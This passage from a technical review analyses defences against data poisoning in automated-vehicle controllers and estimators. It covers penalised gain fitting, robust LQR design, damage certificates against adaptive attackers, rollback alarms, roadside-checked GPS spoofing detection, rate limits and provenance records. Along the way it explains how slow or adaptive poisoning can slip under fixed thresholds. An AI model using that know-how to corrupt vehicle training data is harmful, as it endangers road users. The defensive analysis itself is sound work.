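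Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires measures, where appropriate, against attempts to manipulate the training data of high-risk AI systems. If such a system continues to learn after sale, its developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later learning. The second requirement would matter for a fleet whose own driving becomes training data.

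Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, however. The Act exempts products under the EU's vehicle-approval laws from most of its requirements, but the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. It may also be unclear which parts of a car those rules would cover. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, which analysed the 2021 draft, points out that the law regulates "safety components", but in an automated car almost every component that matters for safety is also essential to driving.

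Engineers can meanwhile turn to voluntary standards. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, matches Regulation 155 with ISO 21434 and Regulation 156 with ISO 24089 in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, gives guidance on the safety of AI in road vehicles, including how to manage its training and test data.

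## Tests of defences

Burbano and colleagues tested two defences against their own backdoor. Both change how engineers compute a controller from recorded data. Other researchers have studied defences for simple learners, image classifiers and vehicle positioning, so applying their results to a braking or steering parameter requires some inference.

### Penalising large gains

The first defence is regularisation, a standard technique. The tuning software adds a penalty that grows with the size of the values it chooses, so it picks a large value only if the records strongly support it. For PID controllers, the penalty is λ(k_p² + k_i² + k_d²), where λ sets its strength.

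The table gives each poisoned controller's peak amplification in decibels, with the plain ratio in brackets. At 0 dB the loop does not amplify, and each additional 6 dB roughly doubles the amplification.

| Poisoned controller | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| PID cruise control | 3.3 dB (1.5) | 0.93 dB (1.1) |
| LQR cruise control | 14.31 dB (5.2) | 14.31 dB (5.2) |
| PID lane keeping | 7.96 dB (2.5) | 3.67 dB (1.5) |
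| LQR lane keeping | 5.44 dB (1.9) | 0 dB (1.0) |

These figures somewhat overstate how well the defence works. Burbano and colleagues tried penalty strengths from 0.01 to 100 and reported the lowest peak for each controller. A manufacturer who did not know about the attack could not choose the strength that way. The comparison also leaves out how well the penalised controllers followed traffic.

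A controller with a single gain K shows what the penalty costs. If the records contain commands u_t and errors e_t, the penalised fit gives

$$K = \frac{\sum_t u_t e_t}{\sum_t e_t^2 + \lambda}$$

Suppose λ equals the sum of the squared errors. The penalty then halves both the part of K that came from falsified commands and the part that came from true ones. K is wrong by the same percentage as before, and the controller responds half as strongly. If λ is large enough, the gains are close to zero whatever the attacker did, and the car is no longer under control.

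Smaller gains don't always reduce resonance either. The worst cruise controller in the earlier example had a gain of 0.25 on the gap error and 0.1 on the relative speed. Halving both would raise its peak amplification from 5.1 to about 7, because the loop would be even more weakly damped.

In the LQR method, the software combines the recorded trajectories using a set of weights and computes the gains from the combination. The penalty restricts the choice of weights, not the gains directly. As the penalty grows, the result approaches the LQR controller for the linear model that best fits the records. If poisoned records make that model describe a different car, the controller will be optimal for that car instead of the real one. In the one-state car, records that make b look like 0.5 instead of 1 lead to K = −1.8, which makes the car oscillate.

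That explains how the penalty can fail, but not why it worked for LQR lane keeping. Perhaps the attack on lane keeping relied on unusual weights, which the penalty suppresses, while the attack on cruise control shifted the best-fitting model.

### Limiting amplification for every possible alteration

The second defence restricts the behaviour of the closed loop directly. The designer decides on the largest change ε that an attacker could have made to any entry in the records, and on the highest acceptable amplification γ. The software then solves

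$$\min_K\; L(K) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|G_K\|_\infty \le \gamma \;\text{ for every alteration up to } \varepsilon$$

where L(K) is the usual measure of performance, calculated from the records as they stand, and ‖G_K‖∞ is the loop's peak amplification. Every possible alteration adds a condition, so there are infinitely many, and no computer could check them one at a time.

Burbano and colleagues work out which cars could have produced the records, allowing for alterations of the permitted size. A quadratic inequality describes this set of cars, and another describes the cars for which a given controller meets the limit. A theorem called the matrix S-lemma then gives a single condition under which the controller meets the limit for every car that could have produced the records.

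The one-state car shows how this works. Suppose the poisoned records suggest b = 0.5 and the designer allows for an error of 0.1, so that b could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. The loop's peak amplification is 1/(1 − |1 + bK|). To keep it at 2 or below, (1 + bK)² must be at most 0.25 for every b in the range. For K = −1.8, define

$$M(b) = 0.25-(1-1.8b)^2, \qquad N(b) = 0.01-(b-0.5)^2$$

N is zero or positive exactly when b is in the range, and the designer needs M to be zero or positive there too. Subtracting five times N from M gives

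$$M(b)-5N(b) = 1.76b^2-1.4b+0.45$$

which is positive for every b. M is therefore always greater than 5N, so it cannot be negative anywhere in the range. Finding the multiplier 5 has replaced infinitely many checks. In the full method, the software searches for the controller and the multiplier together, and ordinary solvers can handle the resulting problem.

The guarantee covers only cars within the assumed range. If the true b is 1, the same controller multiplies the error by −0.8 at each step and amplifies disturbances fivefold, although the designer had set a twofold limit. The software would give no warning, because the calculation is correct for the range it was given.

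A wider range of possible b values makes the problem harder, because one gain can keep the amplification at 2 or below only if the largest b is at most three times the smallest. A range from 0 to 1 would include the true value, but it would also include a car that does not respond to its commands, and no controller can meet the limit for that car. The designer would have to accept a higher limit or find better data. Ordinary sensor errors and differences between the real car and a linear model also use up part of ε.

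The full method is more cautious than it needs to be because, to make the calculation possible, it replaces the limit on each entry with a looser limit on the alterations taken together. For a system with four states, one command and 1,000 records, the looser limit would let an attacker change a single entry by about 95ε. The method therefore protects against more attacks, but it is also more likely to find no controller that qualifies.

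The guarantee is useful against slow poisoning of a recorded batch because it does not depend on how many entries the attacker changed or in what order. It therefore covers a drift that builds up over a year, provided that no entry is wrong by more than ε. A drift that keeps growing will eventually exceed any fixed ε.

Burbano and colleagues tested this design on LQR cruise control, where the penalty had failed. Even with poisoned records, the new controller's frequency response stayed close to the clean controller's. They also state that the attacker could not cause crashes in several simulations, but they do not give the number or report results for alterations larger than ε.

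### Certificates against an attacker who reacts

The robust design protects a batch of records that is already complete. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who watches a system learn and chooses each false record after seeing the current parameters. The paper calculates a certificate, an upper limit on the damage from any attack in which each new record comes from the attacker with a fixed probability ν and the false records stay within a set region.

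Let ℓ(θ) be the harm done when the parameters are θ, for instance the squared error of an estimate. The certificate limits the average of ℓ over an indefinitely long run. To find it, choose a function Φ(θ) that is never negative, and suppose that

$$E[\Phi(\theta_{t+1})]-\Phi(\theta_t)+\ell(\theta_t) \le c$$

for every θ and every false record the attacker may send. When these inequalities are added up over T steps, all the values of Φ cancel except the first and the last. Dividing by T makes the first negligible, and the last can only lower the total, so the average harm is at most c. The remaining task is to find the Φ that gives the smallest c. Bose and colleagues use quadratic functions, which make the search practical for running averages and for linear classifiers.

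The braking estimator is a running average, so the method applies to it directly. Suppose γ = 0.01, the true value is 6 m/s², and honest readings have a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s². The attacker supplies 5% of the readings, each within 3 m/s² of the true value. The best quadratic function gives an upper bound of 0.163 m/s² on the root-mean-square error of the estimate. An attacker who always reports 9 m/s² causes an error of 0.157 m/s². The certificate is therefore nearly exact for this learner, and an attacker who watches the estimate and adapts to it can add at most 0.006 m/s² to the error.

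Slower learning hardly improves the certificate. With γ = 0.001 the limit falls only to 0.151 m/s², but the car takes ten times as long to adjust to new brake pads. If the attacker controls every reading, the limit rises to 3 m/s², the full width of the permitted region, so the certificate gives no useful protection.

Bose and colleagues tested adding random noise to each update as a defence for running averages with 20 parameters. They report that the noise clearly reduced the error under attack. This is puzzling because, with the update rule they print, noise that averages zero cannot reduce the worst possible squared error.

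The tests on linear classifiers used pairs of image categories, such as handwritten 1s and 7s, with 1% to 5% of the records poisoned. Three types of attack did less damage than the certificates allowed, so the true worst case lies between the most damaging attack and the certificate. This gap may be wider than for the running average, because the proof for classifiers replaces several conditions with looser ones that are easier to calculate.

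Using an average is also a weakness for a car, because a low average error over many years could include a short period of dangerous braking. Like Kloft and Laskov's limit, the certificate assumes that honest data never change in character.

### Undoing a poisoned round of learning

When a system learns in rounds, engineers can save its parameters before each round and restore them if the new data look poisoned. Pawlak and colleagues tested an alarm for this purpose on image classifiers. They passed the new task's images through the model before and after training and measured how much each layer's average output had changed. The running total of these changes from layer to layer rose more steeply for poisoned tasks. To set the alarm threshold, they trained the model several times on an early task known to be clean.

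They tested two attacks. One distorted every image in a task, and the other distorted only the images in half of its categories.

| Alarm threshold | Attacks caught, all images distorted | Attacks caught, half the categories distorted | Clean tasks rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value from the clean task | 80% | 60% | 2% |
| 90th percentile of those values | 85% | 70% | 2% |
| 75th percentile of those values | 95% | 80% | 20% |

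The percentages fit a test set of 45 clean and 20 poisoned tasks for each attack, which would make 31% of the tasks poisoned, but the paper reports 8%. The difference matters because false alarms outnumber real ones when poisoning is rare. If the second attack poisoned one task in 1,000, the highest threshold would reject about 22 clean tasks and have a 60% chance of rejecting the poisoned one. The model would learn nothing from the rejected tasks, which for a vehicle might well be the unusual ones, such as the first snow of the year.

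Pawlak and colleagues measured how often the alarm was right, but not how well the model performed after a rollback. They also poisoned only one task in each sequence. The defence always compares against the model from just before the latest task, so a slow attacker could keep the change in each task below the threshold. Hu and Duan's task-to-task verification has the same weakness.

Increasing the model's resistance to change gave mixed results. Making the term that preserves old knowledge ten times stronger reduced the attack's damage to later tasks from 12.6 to 7.4 percentage points but raised the damage to earlier tasks from 3.1 to 7.1 points. Poisoning the first task did the most harm, so engineers would need to check the earliest data with particular care.

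### Trusted measurements from the roadside

A car can also compare suspect readings with a source that the attacker cannot reach. Wang's (2023) University of Washington dissertation, *Data Poisoning Attacks in Transportation and Infrastructure-Enabled Defense Methods*, tested this idea against false GPS signals. Roadside units broadcast their own coordinates over an encrypted radio link, and a passing car works out its position from the signal's strength. Between units, the car uses its motion sensors to update the last position it calculated this way.

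The detector compares each GPS reading with this prediction, allowing for how uncertain the prediction has become. It uses an Isolation Forest, a method that repeatedly splits the data at random points. An unusual reading tends to be isolated after only a few splits. When the detector raises an alarm, the software ignores GPS and resets the car's position to the roadside-based value.

In the gradual attack, the position error started at about one metre and grew by 7% a second, reaching roughly four metres after 20 seconds. The table shows average results for 53 simulated cars in central Seattle, with a roadside unit every 1,500 metres.

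| Detector | False readings caught | Alarms that were real | Delay | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared test | 49% | 53% | 3 s | 5.7 m |
| Cumulative-sum test | 22% | 30% | 14 s | 4.6 m |
| Isolation Forest with roadside data | 84% | 76% | 2 s | 0.4 m |

The new detector caught 67% of the false readings in a test that used recorded trips by 15 real vehicles, with simulated sensors and attacks. Its position error was 0.17 metres, compared with 1.2 metres for the cumulative-sum test and 2.0 metres for the chi-squared test. Much of this difference is due to the roadside data, since the other two detectors had no trusted position to return to after an alarm.

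The benefit shrank when roadside data were missing for longer. With roadside units 1,000 metres apart, the detector caught 83% of the false readings in the gradual attack, and the position error was 0.1 metres. At 2,000 metres, it caught 65%, and the error was 0.6 metres. Each unit had a range of 500 metres, so at the wider spacing about half of a straight road had no coverage.

Wang did not test a roadside unit that gave false information. Encryption protects a message on its way to the car but does not help if the unit itself sends the wrong coordinates. The software would then reset the car's position to the wrong place, and accurate GPS readings would look false.

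Adding sensors does not necessarily provide a trusted source. Wang, Wang and Ban, in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, cite a demonstration in which researchers misled a navigation system that combined several sensors.

The spoofing in the GPS test lasted 5 to 35 seconds. A second experiment by Wang is closer to data poisoning. Traffic software estimated the queue at a signal by fitting lines to travel times reported by passing vehicles, and the attacker altered some of those times. The trusted source was a wired detector in the road, combined with the signal's timetable.

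The results were much weaker. The detector caught 60% of the poisoned signal cycles, and 42% of its alarms were false. Replacing suspect estimates with the trusted ones reduced the average error in queue length from 18% to 14%. When the reported travel times were noisier, the detector caught only 41% of the poisoned cycles, and 72% of its alarms were false. The software also identified only 21% of the vehicles that had sent altered data. Even so, the method gave more accurate queue estimates than three existing methods that search for outliers in the suspect data alone.

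Gaps in the trusted data matter less for a learned braking parameter than for GPS, because brakes wear slowly while a car's predicted position becomes uncertain within seconds. Suppose a roadside sensor could measure a car's full-brake deceleration with an error of 0.3 m/s² per stop. The average of nine stops would be accurate to about 0.1 m/s², easily enough to expose a learned value of 6.6 m/s² where the true value is 6. The stops could be spread over several weeks if the attack were that slow, but engineers would need to know the vehicle's load each time.

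### Limits on how far a parameter can move

Limiting how fast a learned value can change slows gradual poisoning, but it also slows learning from genuine data. The table shows the shortest possible attack times for a car that brakes 100 times a day, if an attacker controls its deceleration readings.

| Largest change per braking | Time for an attacker to raise the estimate from 6 to 6.6 m/s² | Time to adapt from 3 to 6 m/s² after unloading |
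|---|---|---|
| 0.01 m/s² | Less than a day | 3 days |
| 0.001 m/s² | 6 days | 30 days |
| 0.0001 m/s² | 60 days | 300 days |

No limit in the table stops the attack. The strictest one delays a patient attacker by two months, but it is far too strict to let the delivery vehicle's controller adapt to changes in load.

A rate limit is more useful in combination with an independent check. Suppose the estimate can change by at most r per braking, engineers measure the true value every N brakings, and they can detect any error larger than δ. An error of δ can pass one check and grow until the next, so it never exceeds

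$$\delta + rN$$

With r = 0.0001, monthly checks and δ = 0.2, the largest possible error is 0.5 m/s². Allowing the controller to learn ten times faster would raise this to 3.2 m/s² unless the checks became more frequent. The engineers must compare the estimate with a fresh measurement each time, because if they compared it only with last month's estimate, an attacker could add up to 0.2 m/s² every month indefinitely.

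A limit on the total change works however quickly or slowly the attacker poisons the data. The designer can set the limit by calculating how the car would behave at each permitted value. In the one-state car, where the true b is 1, any learned value between 0.6 and 1.8 keeps the amplification at 2 or below. Values below this range make the car oscillate more strongly, and values above it make the car too sluggish.

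But this range is safe only while the true value stays near 1. If a car's true value falls outside the range, its controller can never learn it, and openpilot's limits on its steering values have the same problem. A load sensor would allow a narrower range for each load of the delivery vehicle, but an attacker could falsify that sensor too. These conclusions follow from arithmetic and still need to be tested on a vehicle.

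### Older models, rollback and provenance records

Engineers can catch a slow change by comparing the current model with a much older version kept as a fixed reference. Pawlak and colleagues tested only a comparison with the model from just before the latest task.

Normal wear on the car also makes the current model differ from the old one, so someone has to decide when the difference is legitimate and approve a new baseline, ideally after measuring the car itself. Approving it based on the same driving data would let the attacker's changes into the baseline. The comparison also has to include situations that contain a backdoor's trigger, because the backdoor can't be detected without it.

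Rollback requires a copy of the parameters from before the attack. Suppose a car keeps daily copies for a week, and a steady attack has lasted 60 days when an alarm sounds. The oldest copy already contains almost nine tenths of the false shift. If the system learns from an archive, engineers also have to remove the poisoned records.

An older copy may be clean but out of date. If wear has really reduced a car's braking parameter from 6 to 5.4 m/s² since engineers saved the copy, restoring the old value would make the car brake about 10% too weakly. After a rollback, the car therefore needs a test stop to measure its braking, or at least cautious driving while it relearns.

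Provenance records show which vehicle or supplier each piece of data came from and who has changed it since, which can help engineers decide what to delete. Burbano and colleagues recommend that developers audit their data sources and that policymakers encourage stronger provenance checks, but they tested neither measure. A digital signature added by a car's data logger would reveal later tampering in storage, but not a false reading that the sensor produced before the logger signed it.

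Provenance records would also let a manufacturer limit how much each car contributes to a fleet archive. If no car could supply more than 0.1% of the records, an attacker would need at least 50 cars to control 5% of them. With that limit, engineers would have a basis for the value of ν in a certificate instead of having to assume it.

Provenance checks need not slow learning when the records are complete. However, discarding data whose history is missing could leave the next model with too few examples of rare conditions such as icy roads.
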